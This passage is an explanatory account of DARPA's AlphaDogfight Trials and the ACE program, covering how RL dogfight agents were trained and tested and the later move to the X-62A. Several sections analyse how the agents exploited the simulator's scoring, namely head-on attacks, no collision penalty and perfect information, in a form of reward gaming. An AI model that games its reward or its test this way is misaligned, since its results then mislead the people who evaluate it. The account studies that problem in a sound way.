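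An agent that always faces the same scripted opponent can learn to exploit the script. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) describes an agent whose opponent had a rule to climb whenever it fell below 1,000 meters. The agent learned to drag the fight down to low altitude. When the opponent climbed, the agent followed and gained a large advantage in angle. The dive might gain nothing against an opponent without this rule.

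APL's training system, the Coliseum, came out of a research project that APL began in 2018 to train agents for two-sided games in general. The newest agent fought frozen agents from the store of past versions, and the system added a copy of it to the store when it won often enough. The Coliseum favored opponents with high Elo ratings, whereas Lockheed favored those that had recently done well against the agent in training. An Elo rating is a number that estimates a player's skill from many results. In chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three points out of every four.

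A single rating cannot represent opponents that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Lockheed's policies showed a mild form of this. The Conservative Shooter won more fights against the most aggressive versions of PHANG-MAN than against the most defensive ones (28 on average versus 22), while the Aggressive Shooter did slightly better against the defensive ones (22 versus 19). If the agent struggled against a low-rated opponent's style, Lockheed's method would select that opponent more often. A system that selected only by rating could miss it, although DeMay and colleagues note that users could change how the Coliseum chose opponents.

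### Curriculum learning in place of shaping

APL reduced its dependence on shaped rewards by combining self-play with the curriculum learning described earlier, in which the training scenario becomes more like the full fight each time the agent wins often enough.

*The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021) gives a worked example from Aurora Flight Sciences, another of the eight teams. An agent first trains from directly behind its opponent, then from other offensive positions, then from neutral ones, then from defensive ones. In the hardest stage, it starts directly in front of the opponent. In the first stage, even an unskilled agent will sometimes point its nose at the opponent and earn the real reward, so its designer has less need to invent intermediate rewards.

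The two teams differ on how much work a curriculum saves. DeMay and colleagues write that a well-designed curriculum can make reward shaping unnecessary. Hussain and colleagues list additional reward tuning and environment design among a curriculum's drawbacks, and Aurora's agent also used handcrafted rewards. APL did not publish a comparison of agents trained with and without shaping, so its claim rests mainly on its developers' experience. A curriculum would not have removed the incentive for head-on attacks, because its last stage is the full fight under the simulator's own scoring rule, where an agent would learn whatever tactics won.

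### Differences of a millionth

When Pope and colleagues ran their agents on a different type of graphics processor from the one used in training, differences of about a millionth appeared, and these could turn a win into a loss. The networks, inputs and surrounding software were identical.

To fix this, the team cut the inputs to six decimal places and the actions to two. Two actions that differ by a millionth will then usually become identical. If the values are spread evenly, they will fall on different sides of a hundredth about once in 10,000 times. PHANG-MAN set four controls 50 times a second, so this would happen about once every 50 seconds. Many short fights would then play out identically on both processors, but longer ones could still diverge, and the first mismatch would be a hundredth instead of a millionth. The team did not report how often the outcomes matched afterward.

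Lockheed applied the cut during training, so the policies learned to fly with the coarser values. The cut seems to have done little harm. The score dropped from 111 to 98 when the team applied it to the selector alone in agent 8, then rose to 116 and 134 when the team also applied it to the low-level policies in agents 9a and 9b.

The finding shows that the result of a single fight could depend on differences far smaller than the error of any real sensor. PHANG-MAN was not necessarily less skilled on one processor, because the changes went in both directions and its average win rate may have stayed the same. Flight testers cannot expect a real fight to follow a simulated one from the same start, even if the simulator is very good, so they would have to compare results over many fights. The truncation also reveals little about how the agent would cope with real sensors, since a position given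 to six decimals is still almost perfect information.

### Heron's winning agent

Heron's agent, Falco, also began with soft actor-critic. Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, told Overt Defense that Falco's performance stopped improving and that the company switched to proximal policy optimization (PPO) in about February or March 2020. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy. It also learns only from fights flown by the current version of the policy and then discards them, so it usually needs many more simulated fights than soft actor-critic.

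Falco had no separate selector. Darcey told Janes that Heron won because it used reinforcement learning for everything from controlling the aircraft to making tactical decisions, while other teams relied on expert systems or hierarchies. Ben Bell, Heron's lead machine learning engineer, said in a question-and-answer session covered by Tech Monitor that the company had not tried to add any hand-written expertise.

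Bell ranked the training architecture as the second most important difference. Heron trained a league of agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft, and the final agent fought 102 of them. According to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, Heron's developers said this kept the agent from specializing in one type of opponent. Darcey compared the league to that of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Unlike in plain self-play, the opponents were not all earlier copies of the same agent, and their different rewards pushed them toward different styles, though they all fought in the same simulator.

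Heron also had Falco change its commands only about ten times a second, although the simulator accepted new ones 50 times a second. In a question-and-answer session reported by Aviation Today (2020), Bell said this produced smoother flight and forced the agent to line up a path that would keep the opponent in its sights for the next few seconds. Lockheed's results neither support nor contradict him. Its first Control Zone policy acted ten times a second and its second acted 50 times a second, and the agents that used them scored 52 and 56, respectively. However, the second policy had trained for only a week when it was tested, and Lockheed had also given it a new penalty for flying too close.

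Bell said in Aviation Week's *DARPA* that in earlier trials Heron's Falco agents flew below the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations, and that Heron concentrated on eliminating this before the finals.

Darcey said Falco's reward was simple, based on the angle and distance to the target and "some other things built off of that". He said Heron never told the agent to shoot at the merge. According to Darcey, Heron thinks the agents in the league became so good at basic fighter maneuvers that few could get a steady shot from behind, and many fights ended in draws. Agents that opened with a head-on attack won more often, and Heron kept the agents that won. Falco could still get behind an opponent that avoided the head-on pass.

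This resembles what happened to Lockheed's shooters. Heron's basic reward used the angle and distance to the target, which are the same from in front as from behind, so it also gave no preference to attacking from behind, though one of the unpublished additions may have. The two companies used different algorithms, opponents and control schemes but arrived at the same tactic, most likely because they shared a simulator whose scoring made head-on attacks effective and their rewards did little to discourage such attacks.

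### What "4 billion" counted

Reports often said that Falco had trained on 4 billion fights. *AI Versus Ace* gave the figure as 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to about 12 years of experience, and DIGIT, a technology news site, reported over 4 billion simulations. These cannot have been complete fights, because 4 billion fights in 12 years would last less than a tenth of a second each.

Darcey told Overt Defense that the 4 billion were steps, which he believed were a tenth of a second long. That would come to 12.7 years of simulated flight, close to the figure of 12 years. But in the same answer he gave the total as 31 years, which would require either steps of about a quarter of a second or nearly 10 billion steps. Heron has not explained the discrepancy. A total of 12.7 years would amount to about 1.3 million fights if every fight lasted the full 300 seconds, or about 13 million if they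 averaged 30 seconds. Even 13 million is about 300 times smaller than 4 billion, but both estimates are far larger than the tens of thousands of fights in one of PHANG-MAN's training runs.

Heron trained Falco for a total of about five weeks on its own Nvidia servers. It never published the exact reward, the network design, the makeup of the league or test results for earlier versions. The company's description, as quoted by DIGIT, mentions only "a novel training pipeline, and other innovations". Outsiders therefore cannot check Heron's explanations for the win or determine whether PPO, the league or the slower controls contributed most to it.

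## The August 2020 finals and the dispute over the 5–0 result

The finals ran online from August 18 to 20, 2020. On the first day, the eight teams' agents fought APL's opponents. On the second, they fought one another from starts that ranged from offensive to defensive. The top four then met in a knockout tournament on the third day. Each match consisted of 20 fights from neutral starts, in which neither aircraft has an advantage, and the champion went on to fight a human pilot. DeMay and colleagues give these results:

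| Match on August 20 | Result | Fights without a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin v. PhysicsAI (semifinal) | 13–2 | 5 |
| Heron v. Aurora (semifinal) | 17–2 | 1 |
| Heron v. Lockheed Martin (final) | 16–4 | 0 |
| Heron v. the F-16 pilot "Banger" | 5–0 | 0 |

The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, counted 213 kills and 16 deaths for Heron's agent, Falco, against the other agents. Another of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day.

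The 16–4 score overstates the lead of Heron's Falco over Lockheed's PHANG-MAN. Pope and colleagues write that PHANG-MAN usually lost in the first exchange of nose-to-nose gun attacks, but that Falco often had little health left after those fights. When PHANG-MAN survived the first exchange, it could generally reach a better position and keep it. Falco's lead therefore came mostly from the opening seconds of each fight, and PHANG-MAN may have been the better agent in a long turning fight. A different rule for scoring head-on attacks could have changed the winner.

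### How Banger lost

Banger, whose full name DARPA withheld, flew for the District of Columbia Air National Guard. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Weapons Instructor Course, the Air Force's advanced course for future tactics instructors. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, expected a close match.

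The five fights began from neutral positions at varying altitudes, with guns as the only weapon. Banger started with the tactics F-16 pilots normally use. DeMay and colleagues describe Falco's wins as quick kills at the merge. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) quotes Banger as saying before the last fight, "That initial turn is where I lose a lot of life." His remark fits the way the simulator scored a pass. Pilots learn to begin turning for position as the two aircraft meet, while Falco kept its nose on Banger and kept doing damage.

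Banger had watched Falco's earlier matches and tried to evade the head-on attack. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*, reported that when Banger ducked out of Falco's path, the agent twisted around behind him more easily than a human pilot could. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he survived a little longer in each fight but got past the early merges only in the fifth.

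For that fight he gave up his usual tactics. He said he would try to close the distance between the aircraft and stay either inside Falco's turn or outside the area ahead of its nose. He pulled up to 9 G (nine times the force of gravity) and maneuvered aggressively out of plane. Fighters turning against each other usually stay in roughly the same plane, and a pilot who climbs or dives out of it forces the opponent to aim in a second direction too. The cone that counted as a gun attack was only 2° wide, so even a small error by Falco in that second direction protected him. The Next Web reported that he dived to 13,000 feet and that Falco could not get its nose low enough to shoot.

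This lasted only briefly. Falco got behind him, closed to just under 3,000 feet and destroyed his aircraft. DeMay, who was commentating, described Falco as "saddling up", pilots' slang for settling into position behind an opponent. The fifth win therefore looks conventional, and head-on attacks cannot explain the whole 5–0 result.

Banger never had Falco in his sights. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, Commander Colin Price, who led a US Navy F/A-18 squadron, counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco, an average of three per fight, and none by Banger.

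PHANG-MAN also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course. Pope and colleagues do not name the pilot, who may have been Banger again. They write that PHANG-MAN shot from head-on and from the side, and took advantage whenever the pilot mistakenly gave up a controlling position.

### Errors in the simulated physics

The most general doubt came from Javorsek, the program's manager, who said that Falco might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had thought about, and that some of its behavior had certainly been peculiar. "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed," he added, according to The Next Web. He told Pressman that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone.

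An artifact of this kind would be an error in the physics or in the numerical method, like the one that let OpenAI's simulated seekers surf on boxes. The evidence is against the simplest such error, one that would let a fighter make turns that no F-16 can make. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Falco stayed within the real F-16's limits, including its G limit. Falco and Banger also flew the same simulated aircraft, so neither had an advantage in aircraft performance.

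A subtler error could still have helped Falco more than Banger. If the simulated F-16 lost slightly too little speed in hard turns, both sides could have benefited. But Falco had flown the equivalent of years in the simulator and could have learned exactly how hard to turn, while Banger brought habits from the real jet. Comparing Falco's recorded turns and speed losses with performance data from real F-16s might reveal such an error.

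Javorsek's suggestion remains a conjecture, because nobody has publicly demonstrated an artifact that Falco relied on and he did not say which behavior he found peculiar. In a later paper, Pope, Javorsek and colleagues describe the simulator as high-fidelity and identify no exploited physics error, though they discuss Lockheed's agent, not Heron's. The tiny rounding differences they report helped and hurt unpredictably, so an agent couldn't use them to win.

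The best-documented gap in the simulator's physics helped Banger, the human pilot. Price noted that Banger felt no G-forces, although both aircraft spent a long time turning at 9 G in the last fight. In a real jet, he would have had to tense his legs and abdomen and control his breathing to stay conscious. Price once held 9 G for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and took a nap. He listed freedom from this strain among an AI pilot's main advantages. This may be an advantage in a real aircraft, but it cannot explain the 5–0 score, because Banger didn't feel the strain in the simulator either.

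### Collisions, debris and near-fatal wins

The Center for Public Integrity criticized the head-on attack as dangerous. It said Falco turned toward its opponent at the start of each fight, flew straight at it and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. A pilot who destroys an enemy at such short range may fly into the debris and ruin an engine. The Center attributed the tactic to Falco's lack of any instinct for self-preservation. It called this a sign that AI can find novel solutions, but also a reason to monitor such systems for unintended consequences.

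Price saw an advantage in the same trait. He estimated that a pilot in a head-on pass has about three seconds to aim, fire and avoid the other aircraft. He wrote that an AI would not "waste any brain cells on self-preservation", because avoiding the collision "would just happen".

The published rules mention no collision penalty. Unless Heron added one to its own reward, Falco would not have learned from the score to keep a safe distance.

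A rough calculation indicates how much the attack gained from this omission. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other with a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second. The attacker does damage until it turns away at 9 G, and its opponent keeps going straight. In t seconds the turn moves the attacker about ½ × 290 × t² feet to the side, which gives the following distances between the centers of the two aircraft as they pass:

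| Attacker turns away at (feet) | Damage done by then (units) | Distance as they pass (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.83 | 16 |
| 1,250 | 0.41 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 0.13 | 260 |
| 2,800 | less than 0.01 | 505 |

An attacker that held its aim to 500 feet would collide with an opponent that did not move, because 16 feet is less than an F-16's wingspan. In practice, opponents turn and an aircraft's nose points slightly away from its direction of flight, so the two aircraft would usually pass farther apart. Passes within 100 feet are still about what one would expect from an agent that pressed its attack to the inner edge of the damage zone.

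An attacker that kept 500 feet clear of its opponent would have to turn away almost as soon as it came into range, making the head-on attack useless. One that passed at 100 feet would still do about half the damage. A collision penalty would therefore have weakened the attack considerably, but whether the attack would still have been worth making depends on how much risk the penalty allowed.

The final against Lockheed further supports the self-preservation criticism. Falco often won those fights with little health left, and the simulator counted these wins the same as wins in which Falco was undamaged. A real pilot whose jet had taken nearly enough cannon fire to be shot down might not get home. This objection does not apply to the fights against Banger, who did no damage.

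Pope and colleagues suggest that PHANG-MAN would make a trustworthy copilot or wingman when self-preservation matters most and head-on attacks aren't feasible. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from the losing team, which also suspects that PHANG-MAN's greater restraint was an accident of training.

### Perfect information and the virtual cockpit

Mock called Falco's aim "superhuman", but he said the contest was very different from flying a real F-16. Aviation Today reported that Falco had perfect state information about both aircraft, which a pilot never has in combat. Price thought that giving an AI the sensor data it would need to perform as well in a real fight was "not a small undertaking" and still some way off.

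The contest's organizers concede this criticism. It applies to all of Falco's tactics to some degree, including the conventional attack that ended the fifth fight, because an agent that always knows where its opponent is can't lose sight of it after a dive or a sudden turn.

DeMay and colleagues partly address the question of fairness. APL built a virtual-reality cockpit meant to give the human pilot the same information as the agent. Current and former pilots helped design the display, which showed the opponent's range, closing speed, aspect and relative altitude, along with an enlarged outline of its aircraft. Pope and colleagues add that an icon pointed toward the opponent when it was out of view and that a red overlay flashed whenever the pilot took damage. In some respects, Banger had more information than he would have had in a real F-16.

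Banger still had to read the display, while Falco received exact numbers directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine credited the agent with adjustments at a "nanosecond level", but Falco changed its commands only about ten times a second. Its advantage more likely came from knowing the opponent's exact motion and holding a steady aim. Matching the displays makes the contest fairer to Banger but doesn't show that a real jet could supply an agent with such exact data.

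The equipment may also have hurt Banger's flying. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he wore a headset and flew with a joystick. He could turn his head to follow Falco but felt none of the physical sensations of a hard turn. Pilots rely on such sensations, though Price notes that modern fighters with computerized controls provide less of this feedback than older ones. DeMay and colleagues do not say how much Banger had practiced with the headset, so it is hard to estimate how much the equipment affected his flying.

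Falco trained against other agents, which had no headsets, so it could not have learned to exploit a pilot's trouble with one. Any trouble the headset caused is therefore not evidence that Falco exploited the simulator, but the headset does make the score a poorer measure of how Falco compares with a pilot in a real aircraft.

### Habits from peacetime training

Banger said after the event that Falco was not limited by the training he had received as a pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine concluded that Falco had no training rules to follow and exploited the habits pilots form by following them. Others at the event complained that Falco was practically playing chicken. Sandboxx News replied that a real dogfight has no training regulations.

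That reply is correct, but only up to a point. Nobody forced Banger to obey the rules, and he followed them less and less as the match went on. If he was slow to attack head-on because he had never practiced it, Falco exploited only a habit that came from pilot training and did not need any inaccuracy in the simulator. A criticism based solely on the rulebook therefore does not describe any of the three forms of simulator exploitation.

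According to Price, Navy training rules, like the Air Force's, prohibit gunshots from in front, so most naval aviators don't think of shooting as they approach the merge. He still considered a shot from in front a low-probability one for a human pilot, but he was impressed that Falco could repeatedly refine its aim in so short a time.

Price also described a training habit that makes Falco's aggression look more sensible: two pilots often trade shots early on and then keep fighting until one clearly wins. Afterward, a pilot may proudly show gun footage of the other aircraft, only to find that his opponent had shot him first. Price writes that instructors must repeatedly stress that the real goal at the merge is to shoot first. Training beyond the first shot is useful because missiles can miss, but Falco never learned to treat that shot as a preliminary.

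The simulator did not require lead, so Falco had to solve only part of the problem that Price praised it for solving. He credited it with solving for the plane of motion, range and lead, as a pilot must for a successful gun attack.

### Which tactics exploited the simulator

PHANG-MAN exploited the simulation most clearly when it shot from the side, across the opponent's path. Pressman described the simulated gun as essentially a laser beam, and these shots relied on that, because real bullets aimed the same way would have passed behind the target.

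Some of Falco's attacks during Banger's opening turns probably had the same flaw. A target flying at 450 knots, 30° off a head-on course, moves sideways by more than 90 feet in the quarter second a round takes to travel 1,000 feet. An F-16 is about 49 feet long, so a shot fired with the nose exactly on the target would have missed. Both agents might have learned to aim ahead if the simulator had required it. A more realistic gun could therefore have changed their aim without changing the winner.

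Shooting head-on at an approaching enemy is a real but unreliable option in war, so an agent doesn't exploit a simulator merely by trying it. On the available evidence, however, pressing the attack to 500 feet in every fight exploited both the scoring rule and the unrealistic information. The tactic made sense because the simulator apparently didn't penalize near-collisions or account for the danger of debris, and because exact positions made the aim dependable.

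The maneuvering in Banger's fifth fight is the most likely to reflect genuine skill. Following an opponent through a dive and settling behind it is standard practice, and a slow approach from behind depends much less on the absence of collision danger. Price also admired how efficiently Falco used its energy, meaning its speed and altitude, which an aircraft can trade for each other. A pilot has to watch the instruments to avoid wasting either in a turn, while an agent can track both continuously. There is no published evidence that this skill depended on an error in the flight model, although perfect information about the opponent surely made it easier to apply.

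These judgments come from the rules and from accounts of the fights. Neither APL nor Heron has published a test that repeated Falco's matches with the simulator's flaws corrected one at a time. Ideally, such a test would include retraining the agent under each correction, because rerunning the old agent would show only whether its existing tactic still worked, not whether it could have learned a better one.

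### Whether a dogfight was worth testing

Some critics thought the contest proved little even if Falco had won fairly. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Laboratory, called it "totally AI theater" in FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*. She suspected that DARPA had chosen dogfighting because it was cool and relatively easy to program. The Next Web called dogfighting an outdated battlefield, since dogfights are now more common in films than in war.

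Ian McCulloh, chief data scientist at the contractor Accenture Federal Services, called Cummings's description an oversimplification. He agreed that the result did not show algorithms were ready to replace pilots, but expected it to encourage useful research, particularly on pairing people with machines. The two disagreed less than the headline suggests, because Cummings supported this kind of developmental work and wanted DARPA to follow it with much harder tests.

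*AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020) quotes Javorsek as saying that the need to handle a dogfight "won't go away" even if dogfights become less likely. Price, speaking as a pilot, said it made sense to start with dogfights because training for them teaches aviators to manage their aircraft, weapons and awareness under stress. He said he had never met an above-average dogfighter who struggled with other missions.

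Price's experience is with human pilots, though, and may not apply to agents. A person who can outfly an expert in a dogfight has usually learned many other skills, such as working with a wingman or recognizing a doubtful target. Falco had practiced only one-on-one gun fights, so its success is much weaker evidence about other missions than a person's would be, and the later missions had to be tested separately. The rarity of dogfights limits the military value of Falco's win but is irrelevant to whether the agent exploited the simulator.

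### What five fights can establish

Luck is an unlikely explanation for Falco's 5–0 win. If Falco and Banger had been evenly matched and each fight independent, Falco would have swept the series about 3% of the time (1 in 32). PHANG-MAN also won 5–0, and if the sides had been equal, the agents would have won all ten fights about once in 1,000 tries.

The score is much weaker evidence of the size of Falco's advantage. An agent that won 80% of fights would win all five about a third of the time, and one that won 55% would still do so about once in 20. The results therefore fit anything from a moderate advantage to near invincibility. Price's count of 15 gun attacks to none suggests the advantage was large, but attacks within the same fight are not independent, because Falco could attack more than once after it had gained a good position.

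All five fights also involved the same pilot, who had little chance to look for a weakness. Pressman reported that Falco won all five rounds in under two minutes, which could mean each fight or the total, so Banger had at most about ten minutes against an agent with years of simulated experience. His results improved as he changed tactics, and a longer series might have shown whether he could find a reliable counter.

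Because the fights started from neutral positions, the match did not test whether Falco could escape an opponent already behind it, or how often it would defeat a human pilot when it started with the advantage. Falco did face other agents from such positions on the second day, but they may have defended differently from a human pilot.

More pilots and more fights would have narrowed these uncertainties. DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base, home of the Weapons School, so that other pilots could try to beat the agents, according to *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). Practice there could also have shown how much of Banger's defeat came from unfamiliar tactics and how much from the simulator's rules. If pilots who had practiced head-on attacks began to win, his training habits would explain much of the defeat. But more fights in the same simulator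 could not have shown how Falco would perform with real sensors and bullets.

DARPA officials differed considerably in how much they claimed for the technology. In the speech that opened the finals, before Falco had fought Banger, David Honey, then DARPA's acting deputy director, said that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Mock was more cautious afterward. He called the result "a giant leap" but not definitive evidence of what AI pilots could do, and said it showed an AI that worked "in this specific scenario". In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek likewise restricted the claim to consistently beating a human pilot "in this limited environment".

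Javorsek had said that convincing even a couple of pilots would count as a success. Price, for one, wrote that he was ready to have AI in his cockpit to help use weapons, but not to give it control of the aircraft. Javorsek estimated that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat fighter such as the F-16, and thought that unmanned aircraft would probably get it first.

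## From simulation to the first X-62A flights, 2021–2022

DARPA divided ACE into three phases: simulation, subscale unmanned aircraft and full-size aircraft. In November 2020 it hired Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and PhysicsAI to develop agents for one-on-one, two-on-one and two-on-two fights. DARPA scheduled the full-size flights for 2023, but it skipped the subscale phase, and agents flew a full-size fighter in December 2022.

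### Simulated teams, drones and a jet trainer

APL hosted the new program's first simulated fights, Scrimmage 1, in February 2021. Agents flew two F-16s as a team against a single enemy aircraft, and they had a gun and a missile for distant targets. Unlike in the AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent could shoot down its teammate. Javorsek, who still managed ACE, said the fights let DARPA assess how agents handled rules against firing when a friendly aircraft might be in the way. APL described the setup but gave no scores, so it is unclear how well the agents did.

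By then, Javorsek was mainly concerned about the move to real aircraft. In The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights*, he said that earlier efforts had been brittle at this step because some solutions "can be over-reliant on digital artifacts from the simulation environment". He had raised the same possibility about Falco after the 2020 finals.

DARPA planned to test this in late 2021 with live dogfights between small propeller and jet aircraft. APL began putting algorithms from the simulator onto its own subscale aircraft to prepare for the later steps. Heron also used Falco to fly drones. Its vice president, Brett Darcey, counted 74 flights without a crash, according to a New Yorker report by Sue Halpern that Low (2022) reposted as *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In*. This record suggests that Falco could control a drone reliably,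 but is not evidence that it could win a fight.

For the full-size phase, DARPA first chose the L-39 Albatros, a Czechoslovak jet trainer. I-Connect007's *Calspan Awarded DARPA Air Combat Evolution Contract* (2020) reported that Calspan, a flight research company, would receive $14.1 million to modify up to four L-39s. Janes reported that the L-39 dogfights were tentatively set to start in October 2022, but by 2021 APL expected them in late 2023 and 2024.

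Calspan flew an instrumented L-39 over Lake Ontario 20 times to collect data for a model of how it flies. Engineers had planned every turn, pitch and roll in advance. Phil Chu, a science adviser to ACE, told Halpern that the same stick movement produces a very different turn at low speed than at high speed. Altitude, temperature and an extra fuel tank also change how the plane responds, so a few flights under one set of conditions would not be enough.

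DARPA then turned from the L-39 to the F-16. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence (AI)* covered the new solicitation, and Shephard's *DARPA selects Lockheed Martin for ACE programme* (2022) reported an $11.7 million contract for full-size test aircraft that October. The first flights used the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had already modified. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who joined DARPA in 2021 and took over ACE, said that using it let the program skip the subscale phase and saved a year or more.

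### Measuring pilots' trust

DARPA wanted the pilot to direct a wider battle while an agent flew the dogfight. A pilot who never checked on the agent might miss a dangerous maneuver, but watching it constantly would leave no time for the battle. Hefron said persuading pilots to hand over the controls was probably the program's "paramount challenge". Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reported that SoarTech, one of the eight AlphaDogfight teams, led the trust research in Phase 1. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory ran the experiments with SoarTech.

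The researchers' aim was for trust to match the agent's ability, which sometimes meant lowering it. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, gives a definition based on three probabilities. P_auto is the agent's chance of succeeding at a task, P_man is the pilot's own chance, and P_trust is the pilot's estimate of P_auto. Then

over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto.

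Suppose a pilot would win a fight 60% of the time and the agent would win it 80% of the time. A pilot who puts the agent's chance at 50% will take over and win less often. A pilot who puts it at 70% also underestimates the agent, but correctly leaves it in control and so does not count as under-trusting.

These probabilities are hard to observe in a cockpit, so the Iowa researchers looked for behavior that might reveal trust. In a simulator experiment that Halpern watched in May 2021, software flew a pilot's aircraft in dogfights while he played a simple game in which eight other aircraft on his side had to shoot down eight enemies. The researchers set up some dogfights for him to win and others to put him in danger. An eye tracker recorded how often he looked up to check on the software, and he could stop any dogfight by calling "paddle".

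Katharine Woodruff, a researcher on the study, said most of the pilots trusted the software when it behaved appropriately and took over when it didn't. One pilot who had recently ejected from an aircraft was deeply suspicious of the software. Halpern watched a pilot who stopped fights even when he was in no immediate danger, and who said afterward that he wanted to find the software's limits. Stopping a fight is therefore an imperfect measure of distrust, because a pilot may do it out of curiosity.

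The laboratory also took test pilots up in an L-29, a smaller relative of the L-39, with sensors that recorded their physical responses. A safety pilot in the front seat worked the controls, rather than an agent. The War Zone reports that the safety pilot followed an AI's decisions, while APL describes this person as "acting as the AI". The test pilot in the back was supposed to feel as if an AI were flying. This exposed pilots to real G-forces without the risk of giving an agent the controls, but it could not show how an agent would fly a real jet.

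*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) probably reports on these or similar flights. Nine pilots each managed a mission while monitoring what they treated as an autonomous agent in nine live-flight scenarios. The researchers identified three possible indicators of trust that could be measured in real time: how often pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they looked up to check on it, and their mental workload. They compared these with conventional trust questionnaires. They could not yet tell whether a given level of trust was appropriate, too high or too low, which must be known to calibrate trust.

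SoarTech added three cues to a head-mounted display to help pilots judge the agent. The first showed whether the agent rated its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and pilots found it useful. The second estimated the chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, but Taylor writes that this was difficult to compute and useful only if reliable. The third warned of upcoming hard turns and was not fully working when pilots evaluated it. The agents' assessments changed several times a second, too fast for a person to follow, so the display had to smooth them.

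*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a clearer result from a later experiment, in which pilots did combat tasks during live maneuvers with and without a system that guided their attention. With the system, they performed better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. The autonomy's control of the aircraft was again only simulated. Greater trust is an improvement only if the agent's ability justifies it, and these flights did not test that ability.

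### How software flies the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16D modified to imitate other aircraft, first flew in 1992. *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A* (Casem, 2021) reports that nearly a thousand students and staff at the Air Force Test Pilot School used it to practice testing aircraft with dangerously poor handling. The Air Force renamed it the X-62A in June 2021, during an upgrade that let software take the place of the pilot who controlled the simulated aircraft.

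The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) put $15 million into the upgrade, which involved three main pieces of software. Calspan supplied a new VISTA Simulation System, which runs a model of the aircraft the X-62A is imitating. Lockheed Martin supplied the Model Following Algorithm, which helps the X-62A behave like that model, and the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), which connects the X-62A to an agent.

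SACS gives the agent the aircraft's current state, and the agent chooses a command. SACS then converts that command into lower-level commands for the actuators that move the control surfaces, as *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes. In that paper's 2024 flight tests, the high-level commands set how fast the nose moved up or down (pitch rate) and how fast the aircraft rolled (roll rate). The ACE agents may have used other commands in 2022. The AlphaDogfight agents had worked the flight controls directly.

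A model-following system corrects differences between the real aircraft's behavior and the model's. If the modeled aircraft would roll at 100° per second in response to a command but the X-62A is rolling at only 90° per second, the system moves the control surfaces further until the two rates agree. It can only make corrections within the real aircraft's limits, so it cannot make an F-16 turn harder than its wings and engine allow.

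Safety pilots aboard the X-62A can switch the software off and fly the aircraft themselves. The aircraft also has a "safety trip" that automatically disconnects the simulation system if it goes outside preset limits, which AFRL calls a safety sandbox. The safety trip differs from run-time assurance, which overrides an agent's unsafe commands. Because an agent's mistake need not endanger the aircraft, engineers could test software they would not yet trust in an uncrewed one. Matthew Niemiec, who led AFRL's work on the aircraft, expected this to increase the rate of autonomy testing tenfold.

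### Narrowing the sim-to-real gap

The most direct way to narrow the sim-to-real gap is to improve the aircraft model. Engineers fly planned maneuvers, record how the aircraft responds, and adjust the model until it predicts the same response. If y_t is the recorded response at time t and ŷ_t(ψ) is the model's prediction with parameters ψ, they might choose the ψ that minimizes

Σ (y_t − ŷ_t(ψ))².

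The parameters could include drag or how strongly the elevator pitches the nose up. A close fit is reliable only near the conditions the engineers flew, and an agent may learn to fly outside those conditions if that wins fights.

Another method is to randomize the simulator's parameters, often called domain randomization. Instead of training in a single simulated aircraft, the agent trains in many slightly different ones. Its designers look for the policy with the highest average reward across them,

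E_ψ [ E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | ψ ] ],

where the outer average is over randomly chosen parameters. Suppose an aircraft rolls at 100° per second but takes 0.1 seconds to respond when the agent tells it to stop. An agent that learned in a simulator with no delay will roll about 10° too far. One that trained with delays from 0 to 0.2 seconds has an incentive to roll more gently as it nears the right angle. If it can observe its recent commands and their effects, it may even learn to estimate the delay and correct for it.

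The designers have to choose a range of variation wide enough to include the real aircraft, but not so wide that the agent becomes overly cautious and gives up performance it could safely have used. Randomization also does not correct flaws that every version of the simulator shares. If none of the versions penalizes near-collisions, an agent trained in a thousand of them still has no incentive to avoid near-collisions.

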